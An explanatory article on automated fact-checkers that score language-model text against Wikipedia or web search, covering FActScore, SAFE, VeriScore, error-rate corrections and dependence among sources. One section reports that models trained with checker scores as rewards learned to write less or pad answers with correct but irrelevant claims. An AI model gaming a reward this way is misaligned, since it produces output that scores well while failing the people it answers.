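# Web and Encyclopedia Evidence as the Standard of Truth for Automated Fact-Checkers

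## How a fact-checking program uses an encyclopedia or a search engine to decide what is true

An automated fact-checker is a program that looks up evidence for the assertions in a text and returns a verdict on each one. Researchers first proposed such programs to help journalists and content moderators. Much of the recent work is instead on checking the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluent prose that mixes true and false statements.

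Checking machine-written text by hand is expensive. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4 to check because its 110 to 155 words contained some 26 to 41 separate facts. A program does the same job for pennies. It checks each fact against a knowledge source, the body of text it may search, such as a copy of Wikipedia, a list of approved sites or the open web. Errors and omissions in that source can carry over into the program's verdicts, however well it interprets the text.

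### One biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Ilse Varnholt, an imaginary botanist, and gets this answer: "Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist who joined Aarhus University in 1938. She described forty species of moss and won the Lindqvist Medal."

The checker first uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because they often mix true and false information. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. The Varnholt text yields five claims: she was Danish, she was a botanist, she joined Aarhus University in 1938, she described forty species of moss, and she won the Lindqvist Medal. Another splitter might treat joining the university and the year of joining as separate claims, making six.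 This can change the final score, which is the fraction of claims that are supported. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that an earlier checker extracted four overlapping claims from a single remark about a Napoleonic museum, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

Before searching, the checker makes each claim self-contained by replacing pronouns with names, because a search for "She won the Lindqvist Medal" doesn't identify who "she" is. Some systems rewrite the claims in a separate step. VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, produces self-contained claims without a separate step by having the language model read up to three sentences before the one it is splitting into claims and one sentence after it.

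The program next turns the claim into a search query. VeriScore pastes the claim into Google as written, while other systems have a language model write the query. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) generates two queries per claim, because a single query worded like the claim tends to return pages that agree with it.

To check a claim against Wikipedia, Min and colleagues split each page into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and keep the five passages from the subject's own page that best match the claim. A web checker instead uses the results that the search engine ranks highest. VeriScore keeps up to ten results, but only the title, link and snippet of each (the snippet is the line or two of text that Google shows under the link). A snippet can easily leave out the sentence that matters. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a later checker, FaStFact, that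 reads longer stretches of the page for this reason.

Suppose the search returns one short encyclopedia article. According to the article, Varnholt was a Danish botanist who joined Aarhus University in 1948 and described forty species of moss. It doesn't mention a medal. A language model then receives each claim together with the article and gives a verdict.

| Claim about Varnholt | In the article | Three-way verdict | Two-way verdict |
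|---|---|---|---|
| She was Danish | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| She joined Aarhus University in 1938 | 1948 | Refuted | Not supported |
| She described forty species of moss | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal | No mention | Insufficient | Not supported |

The model should judge a claim only by the retrieved text, but what it learned in training can also influence its verdict. In one example from Min and colleagues, a checker with access to Wikipedia accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. The checker probably relied on his name.

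The last step is to calculate factual precision, the share of a text's atomic claims that the knowledge source supports. Here it is three out of five, or 60%. With the six-claim split of the same two sentences, checked against the same article, it would be four out of six, or 67%.

### From a fixed encyclopedia to the live web

Early fact-checking systems were built to treat Wikipedia as the standard of truth. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write short claims from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then alter many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping names. In a second round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They took their evidence from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and were told not to use their own knowledge,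 so a claim that repeated a wrong date from Wikipedia would be labelled as supported.

The program that Thorne and colleagues built for the task already followed the same steps as modern fact-checking programs. It found pages whose words resembled the claim, picked out the sentences most likely to be relevant, and classified the claim against them. It performed poorly, giving the right label with the right evidence 31.87% of the time. Regardless of evidence, it gave the right label 50.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

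FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced five years later, kept Wikipedia (the copy of 1 April 2023) and changed what went in. The claims now came out of machine-written biographies, and the result was a score for the model that wrote them: the factual precision of each biography, averaged over all the people for whom the model did not decline to answer. The definition rests on three assumptions, which the paper states openly:

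1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. Every fact carries equal weight.
3. The pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold there "to a reasonable degree", and they also checked a few unsupported facts against the wider web. The assumptions still fit some cases poorly. Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but someone else invented the metal detector he is known for, and two annotators disagreed over whether "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" is supported. The second assumption gives Varnholt's nationality and her medal the same weight, even if a reader cares more about one than the other.

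A checker that relies on one encyclopedia works better for biographies than for questions about a new product or last week's news. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models* and compared its verdicts with human annotators' verdicts. SAFE splits the text into claims using much the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites vague references, drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question, and then searches repeatedly before deciding. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to clarify and screen it, five to write queries, five to Google, and one for the verdict.

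The move to Google gave fact-checkers broader evidence but no fixed standard, since nobody can rerun a check against the Google of April 2023 as they can against the Wikipedia of that month. Fang and Mackenzie point out that commercial search results vary with time, place and software version, so a score may change because of the search engine rather than the model being tested. Their own tool pools results from five search engines through software that the user runs and configures, but they concede that its results will still drift as the web changes.

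VeriScore, also from 2024, uses Google too, but its main change is to check only verifiable claims. FActScore and SAFE break down everything in a text, including opinions and figures of speech. Song and colleagues extract only claims that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." They also adopt a correction for length from SAFE. A model could reach perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so the score combines precision with a rough measure of recall. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the typical number of claims in answers to that kind of question, recall is S divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K at 20, the Varnholt biography has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.15 and a final score of 0.24. As Jafari, Allan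 and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision*, K is an unreliable guide to what a good answer should contain because it is based on what other models happened to write.

All these systems grade machine-written text or claims made up for the purpose. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead uses 4,568 claims that people had really made, taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them from the open web, using a search restricted to pages older than the claim so that it would not turn up the journalists' own debunking. Even so, about 6% of answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

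Results on AVeriTeC also show how much the evidence improves accuracy. A later paper, *ClaimCheck* (2025), reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, judged 53.2% of the development claims correctly without evidence. A system that used the same model with a store of saved web pages judged 72.4% correctly. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false, and 61% of the development claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence.

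Since 2025 the newest designs have been search agents, language models that decide when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains such an agent with one reward for the correct label and another for finding the correct evidence, to discourage lucky guesses. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses an agent that goes through long research reports piece by piece and searches the web for each statement. *DailyReport* (2026) has its checker open whole pages and treat any sources the report cites as key evidence. This makes sense as a test of honest citation, but it means that some of the evidence used to judge a report comes from the report's own citations.

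EAVer, the agent that Zheng and colleagues describe, groups related claims and reuses evidence within each group, so it needs only about 3 searches per text, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE in the same tests. Part of the reduction comes from skipping the search when the agent is highly confident about every claim in a group. The standard of truth for those claims is then what the model retained from its training, rather than a published source. On one test set, the high-confidence verdicts were right 85.1% of the time. An untrained model is much worse at assessing its own knowledge. On a human-annotated set, the same small model, before training and without search, passed about 90% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 36% for the trained agent.

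In practice, the agents have not replaced the older tools. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it on GPT-5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore for its long-form tests. FActScore's biography questions are still widely used, often with a newer checker scoring the answers. FEVER's 2017 copy of Wikipedia is no longer in use, but systems such as Veri-R1 still use FEVER's three labels.

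### What silence counts for

The article neither confirms nor denies the claim about Varnholt's medal, so the label depends on the checker's design. A three-way checker returns "insufficient". A two-way checker can only choose between "supported" and "not supported", so it gives the medal the same "not supported" label as the wrong year.

FEVER strictly separates refuted claims from claims without enough evidence. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found more explicit evidence. AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. FActScore instead uses a single label, "not supported", both for facts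 that Wikipedia contradicts and for facts it doesn't cover.

VeriScore started with three verdicts but dropped to two because contradicted claims were rare. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, and they found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive. They then merged the last two groups into "unsupported". On these figures, about 94% of the claims VeriScore would label "unsupported" are inconclusive. Jafari and colleagues, who kept three labels in 2026, also found far more "not supported" claims than "contradicted" ones, and "not supported" was the largest group for all six models and all three kinds of question.

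A source's failure to mention a claim is good evidence against it only if the source would have mentioned it if it were true. Min and colleagues give two examples from the same batch of errors. A chatbot credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentions the other. Film pages list their casts, so the omission is decent evidence of an error. The chatbot also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities over the years, which his page doesn't mention. Plenty of actors give money without Wikipedia recording it, so that omission is very weak evidence. A score with only two labels treats both cases alike. The second kind of omission is presumably the usual one for long-tail entities, which are people or things that little has been written about.

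### Supported and true

Suppose the university's staff records show that Varnholt did arrive in 1938, whoever wrote the encyclopedia article mistyped the year, and the medal was real too. Then every claim in the chatbot's biography is true, but its factual precision is still 60%. If the chatbot had repeated the encyclopedia's mistake and written 1948, the score would have risen to 80%.

A claim is "supported" when it agrees with a given source, even if the claim is false. Min and colleagues explicitly choose to measure support. They hold that truthfulness should depend on a source that the end user considers trustworthy, and they set aside whether a fact is "globally true or false". This choice makes sense because sources often disagree with one another, and two annotators can agree on what a page contains far more easily than on what actually happened.

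Papers tend to lose the distinction between unsupported and false claims when they report results outside the methods section. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting a model's "hallucination rate" by 23.1 percentage points. That rate was measured with VeriScore, so strictly it is the share of claims that Google's results did not support that fell. FactSearch labels its claims "factual" and "not factual". A reader who takes such labels at face value assumes that the source is right and reasonably complete on the subject.

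### What the scores are for

Researchers first used these scores to compare models. Min and colleagues ranked twelve language models and a set of human-written biographies, and the human-written ones scored highest. Checking all 6,500 texts by hand would have cost $26,000. Song and colleagues ranked sixteen models and found that a model's score on one kind of writing does not always predict its score on another.

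The score can also serve as a reward in training, which is riskier because a model learns to write whatever the checker approves. To use VeriScore this way, Chen and colleagues first had to cut its time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. When they rewarded precision alone, models learned to write less, because an answer with one supported claim can score as well as an answer with fifty. Rewarding detail as well encouraged correct but irrelevant claims. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward adds three terms: the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, a bonus that grows slowly with the number of supported claims, and a bonus if another model prefers the answer to a reference answer.

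This kind of training may not make models more factual. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five such methods, including that one, on a single base model. Apart from two long-form cases, none did significantly better than the untrained model. The test somewhat disadvantages Chen and colleagues' method, which was trained for a tenth of its published number of steps. More awkwardly, changing the evidence source or the language model that acts as judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

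Readers can also use FactSearch to check a chatbot's answer themselves. They paste in the answer and see each claim with a label, a short explanation and links to the sources, for about two cents. In Fang and Mackenzie's example, the tool flags the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. When its sources disagree, it tends to label the claim "not factual", on the view that wrongly flagging a true claim does less harm than passing a false one. Readers can catch such mistakes by checking the links, which they couldn't do with only a model's average score.

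## How errors and gaps in the source change the score

An average score of 60% could come from a chatbot that gets two claims in five wrong, or from an accurate chatbot checked against an encyclopedia with gaps and mistakes, as with the Varnholt biography. To tell which, one needs to know how often the checker passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

Let t be the share of a model's claims that are true, c the chance that the checker finds a true claim supported, and e the chance that it finds a false claim supported. The true claims add tc to the score and the false claims add (1 − t)e, so the measured score is

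m = tc + (1 − t)e.

If 700 of 1,000 claims are true, with c = 0.90 and e = 0.02, the checker passes 630 of the true claims and 6 of the 300 false ones, for a score of 0.636. This score treats "refuted" and "insufficient" as the same verdict, as a checker with only two verdicts does.

A true claim can fail because the source doesn't contain it, because the search misses the right page, or because the language model misreads the passage. Coverage is the share of true claims that the source contains and the checker can find. It doesn't account for misreadings, so c will usually be a little lower than coverage. A false claim can pass because the source contains the same mistake, because the search returns a page about a namesake, or because the language model relies on its own memory, as it probably did with Samuel Oboh.

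Rearranging the formula gives m = e + (c − e)t, so the score runs in a straight line from e, when every claim is false, to c, when every claim is true. This narrower range shrinks the differences between models. With c = 0.90 and e = 0.20, a model that becomes ten points more truthful gains only seven points on the score.

Whether the score is too high or too low depends on t. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the value of t at which the score is correct, which in the present notation is e/(e + 1 − c). In the paper's example, c is 0.90 and e is 0.30, so the score is too high for any model whose true share is below 0.75 and too low for any model above it. If e is 0.02 instead, that threshold drops to about 0.17. A checker that rarely passes a falsehood but misses a tenth of the truths will therefore understate the true share of almost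 any model that people would want to test.

### A correction from medical testing

Anyone who knows c and e can recover the true share by solving the formula for t:

t = (m − e)/(c − e).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. In their setting, t is the share of people who have a disease, c is the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects), and e is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, or one minus the specificity.

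*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people (3.1%). The formula lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because e was estimated from only 32 people. If the test had wrongly flagged two of them, e would have been 6.3%, and the corrected share of infected women would have been below zero.

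A negative answer means the assumed c and e can't both be right, since the observed rate must lie between them. The formula also fails when c equals e, because the denominator is zero. Such a test is as likely to flag healthy people as ill people, so its positive rate is the same however many people are ill. The estimate becomes very unstable well before c and e are equal, because its variance grows with 1/(c − e)².

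Researchers have recently applied the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above, where c is the judge's true-positive rate and e is its false-positive rate. To estimate the two rates, Lee and colleagues have people label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of t.

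Their results on real data are less encouraging because the corrected estimates were imprecise. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, to correct one judge's estimates of how often each of six models wins. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they compared on that benchmark was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough to do so.

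### Gaps that reverse a ranking

Suppose 85% of model A's claims are true and 92% of model B's are. A writes mostly about famous people, and the source confirms 95% of its true claims. B writes about obscure ones, and the source confirms only 70%. For both, the checker passes 2% of false claims. Then

- A scores 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.81
- B scores 0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.65

B is seven points more truthful than A but scores 16 points lower. A much smaller gap in c would also reverse the ranking. With everything else fixed, A scores higher than B if B's c is below about 0.88.

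With the right c for each model, the correction gives 0.85 for A and 0.92 for B. If the average value, 0.825, is used for both, the correction gives 0.98 for A and 0.78 for B, which increases A's false lead from 16 points to 20.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this pattern in real data, though its judges graded exam answers and did not look up evidence. The exam had an answer key, so each model's true accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower and another scored it 11.5 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single shared estimate of each judge's error rates, these deficits grew to 33 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. This happened because the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers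 than Qwen's. For the first judge, c − e was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence but revealed little about the difference between the models. For the first judge, the interval for that difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from a model's accuracy on the labelled sample and uses the judge's grades only to refine it. It put the right model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the shared correction produced a "significant" difference between them, even though the judge's error rates on the two models had looked similar enough to justify sharing a correction.

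Fact-checkers seem at least as vulnerable to this problem as exam graders. Two models that answer the same questions can still make different claims, and one may include more details that few websites mention. If developers use the score as a training reward, they also reward the model for favoring well-documented claims over equally true obscure ones.

### Errors that the model and the source share

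For a model with t = 0.70 and c = 0.90, the score is 0.636 when e is 0.02, as in the first calculation, and 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 when e is 0.20. The score rises by more than five points even though the model is no more truthful. Someone who corrects the new score with the old value of e will conclude that the true share has risen from 70% to 76%.

The rise could happen if the model learned some of its mistakes from the pages the checker searches, or if people published the model's mistakes on those pages. The harm to readers is greater than one would expect from the change in the score, because the share of claims marked "supported" that are false goes from less than one in a hundred at the lower value of e to about one in twelve at the higher value.

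The value of e can be very different from the source's error rate. An encyclopedia with one wrong statement in a hundred might still confirm a large share of a particular model's false claims if the model learned them from that encyclopedia, or hardly any if the model made them up. So even a careful audit of the encyclopedia isn't enough to determine e.

### Why c and e are hard to measure

The correction works only if the values of c and e hold for the checker, the model and the kind of claim being scored. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and so don't change between sets of answers. That is doubtful for a fact-checker, because c depends on how much people have written about the subject. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate error rates for each group in such cases. For a fact-checker, this would mean one c for famous people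 and another for obscure ones, with enough labelled claims in each group to estimate it.

The error rates must also be for the same unit as the score. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents as they carried out transactions caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, but the failure rate to be corrected was per turn of conversation. The paper therefore offers its estimate, that true failures are three to six times as common as reported ones, only as an illustration. Likewise, a checker's accuracy on whole sentences can't be used to correct a score that counts atomic claims.

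More labelling would resolve these difficulties. It is harder to find labels that are better than the source. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, which is reasonable when the question is which answer people prefer. But people who annotate factual claims often work from the same encyclopedia or search engine as the program. An annotator who reads the article on Varnholt will mark "she joined Aarhus University in 1938" as unsupported, and so will the checker. Their agreement counts as a success even though the claim is true. Error rates measured this way include the program's misreadings but not the source's gaps and mistakes. A score corrected with them is therefore the share of claims that a careful person would find supported in the source, rather than the share that are true.

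To measure c properly, researchers need true claims, including some that the source lacks, which they have verified through other evidence such as staff records or a specialist's knowledge. If they take their true claims from the encyclopedia, c will be close to 1 because the encyclopedia already contains those claims.

To measure e, researchers need to find false claims that the source confirms, but an annotator using the same source will label those claims as true. The estimate will therefore be near zero whether the real figure is 0.02 or 0.20. *Catching One in Five* makes a related point that, without independent human data, a judge's reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. Researchers could instead alter true sentences, as the FEVER annotators did, and count how many of the altered ones pass. This method would probably underestimate e, because an encyclopedia is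 unlikely to contain a mistake invented for a test, whereas a chatbot may have learned its mistakes from the encyclopedia.

Medical researchers often lack a perfect test too, a problem that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses. Researchers commonly compare the results of several imperfect tests, but this requires an assumption about how the tests' errors are related. Two fact-checkers that both search the web tend to miss the same facts and accept the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

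Without good measurements of c and e, researchers can at least report a range for the true share. If a model scores 0.636, c is between 0.70 and 0.95, and e is between 0 and 0.20, then the true share is between 58% and 91%. That range is wider than many of the differences that leaderboards report.

### How much a second page adds

When a page is unreliable, how much it helps to find another that agrees with it depends on where the second page got its information.

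The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. For simplicity, let c now be the chance that a single page supports a true claim, and e the chance that it supports a false one. A supporting page then has a likelihood ratio of c/e. In the example above, this is 0.90/0.02 = 45 before the shared errors appear and 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 afterwards. The ratio multiplies the odds that the claim is true. If 70% of the model's claims are true, those odds start at 7 to 3, and one supporting page raises them to 105 to 1 without the shared errors, or 10.5 to 1 with them.

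A second page that is equally reliable and fully independent multiplies the odds by the same ratio again. An exact copy of the first page adds nothing, because it would have turned up whether or not the claim was true. If there is an even chance that the second page is a copy, its ratio falls in between. In the weaker case, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20), or about 1.6.

| Second supporting page (c = 0.90, e = 0.20) | Its likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
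|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| A copy of the first | 1 | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| Even chance of being a copy | 1.6 | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| Independent | 4.5 | 47 to 1 | 98% |

More reliable pages don't help much when the second page may be a copy of the first. With e at 0.02, agreement from an independent second page would multiply the odds by 45, but agreement from one with an even chance of being a copy less than doubles them. Such a page can never more than double the odds, however reliable the pages are, because half the time it would repeat the first page's claim even if that claim were wrong.

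A checker could also require two supporting pages before it passes a claim. If the pages are independent, c falls to 0.81 and e to 0.04. The model's score drops from 0.69 to 0.58, but the share of passed claims that are false also drops, from nearly 9% to about 2%. If the second page is always a copy of the first, both figures stay the same as under the one-page rule.

### Philosophers on witnesses who agree

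In section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a man makes this mistake when he buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Wittgenstein uses the image to discuss whether someone can check one memory against another, for instance by picturing a page of the timetable to confirm when a train leaves. He answers that the picture can't confirm anything unless it can itself be tested for correctness, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent". This is a stronger demand than a ban on counting copies, because even a single copy of the paper confirms nothing unless there is some way to find out whether the paper is right.

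Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and in particular whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, so a rule that gives weight to every reliable person would count each of them. Goldman thinks that only the guru should count, and he argues for this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that the second does. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

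[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the value of the first expert's opinion alone. If the second expert is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so it has no effect. Goldman shows that a follower can add nothing even if he doesn't follow blindly or constantly. Someone who repeats the first expert's opinions only 40% of the time still adds nothing if he is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

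An extra opinion therefore counts only if its holder was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have reached the belief separately, like another eyewitness or a scientist with a different experiment. Or she may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. In both cases she might have caught a mistake. A small group of such people can outweigh a large group of followers, which is why Goldman wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered them. Under majority rule, dependence among opinions can even make a group less competent than its members are individually. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* uses theorems about jury votes to try to estimate this effect.

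John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should presume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, arguing that people in the same field are very often influenced by a third expert. His objection applies at least as well to web pages, many of which draw on the same press release or encyclopedia article.

Jennifer Lackey objected to this way of discounting opinions in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), explains her argument with the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student sees that Beth and Chad have given one answer and Anna another, but also that Chad copied from Beth. Lackey replies that Chad's agreement is still some evidence that Beth is right if he checked her working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. His answer adds nothing if he copied without thinking, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality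 and sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Her point about careful copying seems right, and it fits Goldman's formula. A Chad who checks is more likely to copy a correct answer than an incorrect one, so the second bracket is greater than 1. Whether to call him "dependent" is largely a matter of wording. An editor who checks a footnote before repeating a claim from Wikipedia also adds some support, while a website that automatically republishes the article adds none.

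Barnett doesn't accept that irrationality explains the remaining cases. He imagines that Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. None of them has copied anyone, and all are equally rational, yet an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether one could have predicted it in advance. If one person's opinion makes another's certain, the two together are no stronger evidence than one alone. By this test, two websites that separately take a wrong birth date from the same register count as one piece of evidence, although neither copied the other.

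The language model under test has already made the claim when the checker looks for support, so c and e in the score formula correspond to the two probabilities in Goldman's second bracket, with the model as the first expert and the source as the second. The source's support is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the source is more likely to support the model's true claims than its false ones. If a chatbot only recited the encyclopedia that the checker searches, the checker would find every claim supported, true or false, so c and e would both be 1. The chatbot would score 100% however many errors the encyclopedia contained, and no correction could recover the share of its claims that were true, because c − e would be zero.

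## Comparisons with human fact-checkers

Developers usually show that a checker works by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same claims. The result depends on who the people were, what they could read, and how the developers handled disagreements.

### SAFE and the FActScore annotators

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE, the checker that searches Google, against existing labels that Min and colleagues had collected from human annotators for FActScore. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, SAFE gave the same verdict as the annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. Wei and colleagues then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

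Some of that 72% agreement is due to chance, since two judges who each pass 60% of claims at random will agree on 52% of them. Human annotators also agreed with one another far more often than SAFE agreed with them. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their texts to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which chatbot had written the text.

The comparison also confounds the checker with the source, because the annotators checked claims against English Wikipedia while SAFE searched Google. If a newspaper had reported Varnholt's medal and Wikipedia hadn't, a careful annotator would mark the claim as unsupported and SAFE would mark it as supported, though neither had misread anything. A referee with access to the whole web would side with SAFE. The Decoder instead attributes SAFE's success to the fact that people often rely on memory or subjective judgment. That seems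 unlikely to be the main reason here, since the annotators' task was to check each relevant claim against Wikipedia. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Verify with Caution* (2025), found that unequal access to information is a major source of apparent error in automatic checkers.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) largely removed this difference by letting human annotators use anything on the internet. Three university students judged 786 claims from 18 machine-written biographies. SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5% of claims, while FActScore's program, which reads a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0%. SAFE's agreement with humans was about 12 points higher than in the original comparison, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from differences between Wikipedia and Google. The texts and annotators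 were different too, so it's hard to say how much.

SAFE also made mistakes. It rejected the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations because a search snippet listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the words "Academy Awards", though the 50 nominations were for awards of all kinds. Zhao and colleagues' checker, which reads a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page doesn't support the claim, agreed with the students on 89.3% of claims.

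### Checking only the disagreements

SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of claims, and SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements. If all the shared verdicts were right, SAFE was right on about 93% of all claims (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%), and the annotators on about 77%. But the sample included no shared verdicts, and if a tenth of those were wrong, SAFE's figure would drop to 86%.

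Re-examining only the disagreements can raise a checker's measured accuracy but never lower it, because the original comparison already counts every disagreement as the checker's mistake. Medical researchers call this practice "discrepant resolution". According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration described it as inadequate on its own for judging a new diagnostic test against an imperfect standard. Re-examining a random sample of the agreements as well would have improved the SAFE study, if the referees had better evidence than the annotators and SAFE did.

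### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

Wei and colleagues originally wrote that language models with search could achieve "superhuman rating performance". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in a post that "superhuman" here seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. In the same post, which ForkLog reproduced, he added that he couldn't tell much about the human subjects from a quick read.

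Min and colleagues' paper does describe the annotators. They were freelancers on the hiring site Upwork who listed fact-checking as a skill, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. That makes them better qualified than Marcus assumed. Still, most texts had only one annotator, and none could use the sources a professional would turn to after Wikipedia. Marcus was right that the study didn't compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers working in their usual way. In the later conference version of the SAFE paper, Wei and colleagues make the narrower claim that language models can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

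### Right on average, wrong on individual claims

Min and colleagues tested their program mainly by comparing its average score with the annotators' average, which is easier to match than their judgments of individual claims. The annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3%. A version of the program built on the open model LLaMA gave them 58.7%, and a version built on ChatGPT gave them 65.1%. But the ChatGPT version was better at identifying the individual claims that the annotators had marked as unsupported. Its F1 score, which combines missed claims and false alarms, was 80 out of 100, compared with 71 for the LLaMA version.

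The LLaMA version got the average right because it wrongly rejected about as many claims as it wrongly passed. Its errors didn't balance for PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. It scored that chatbot's biographies at 61.6%, ten points below the annotators' score.

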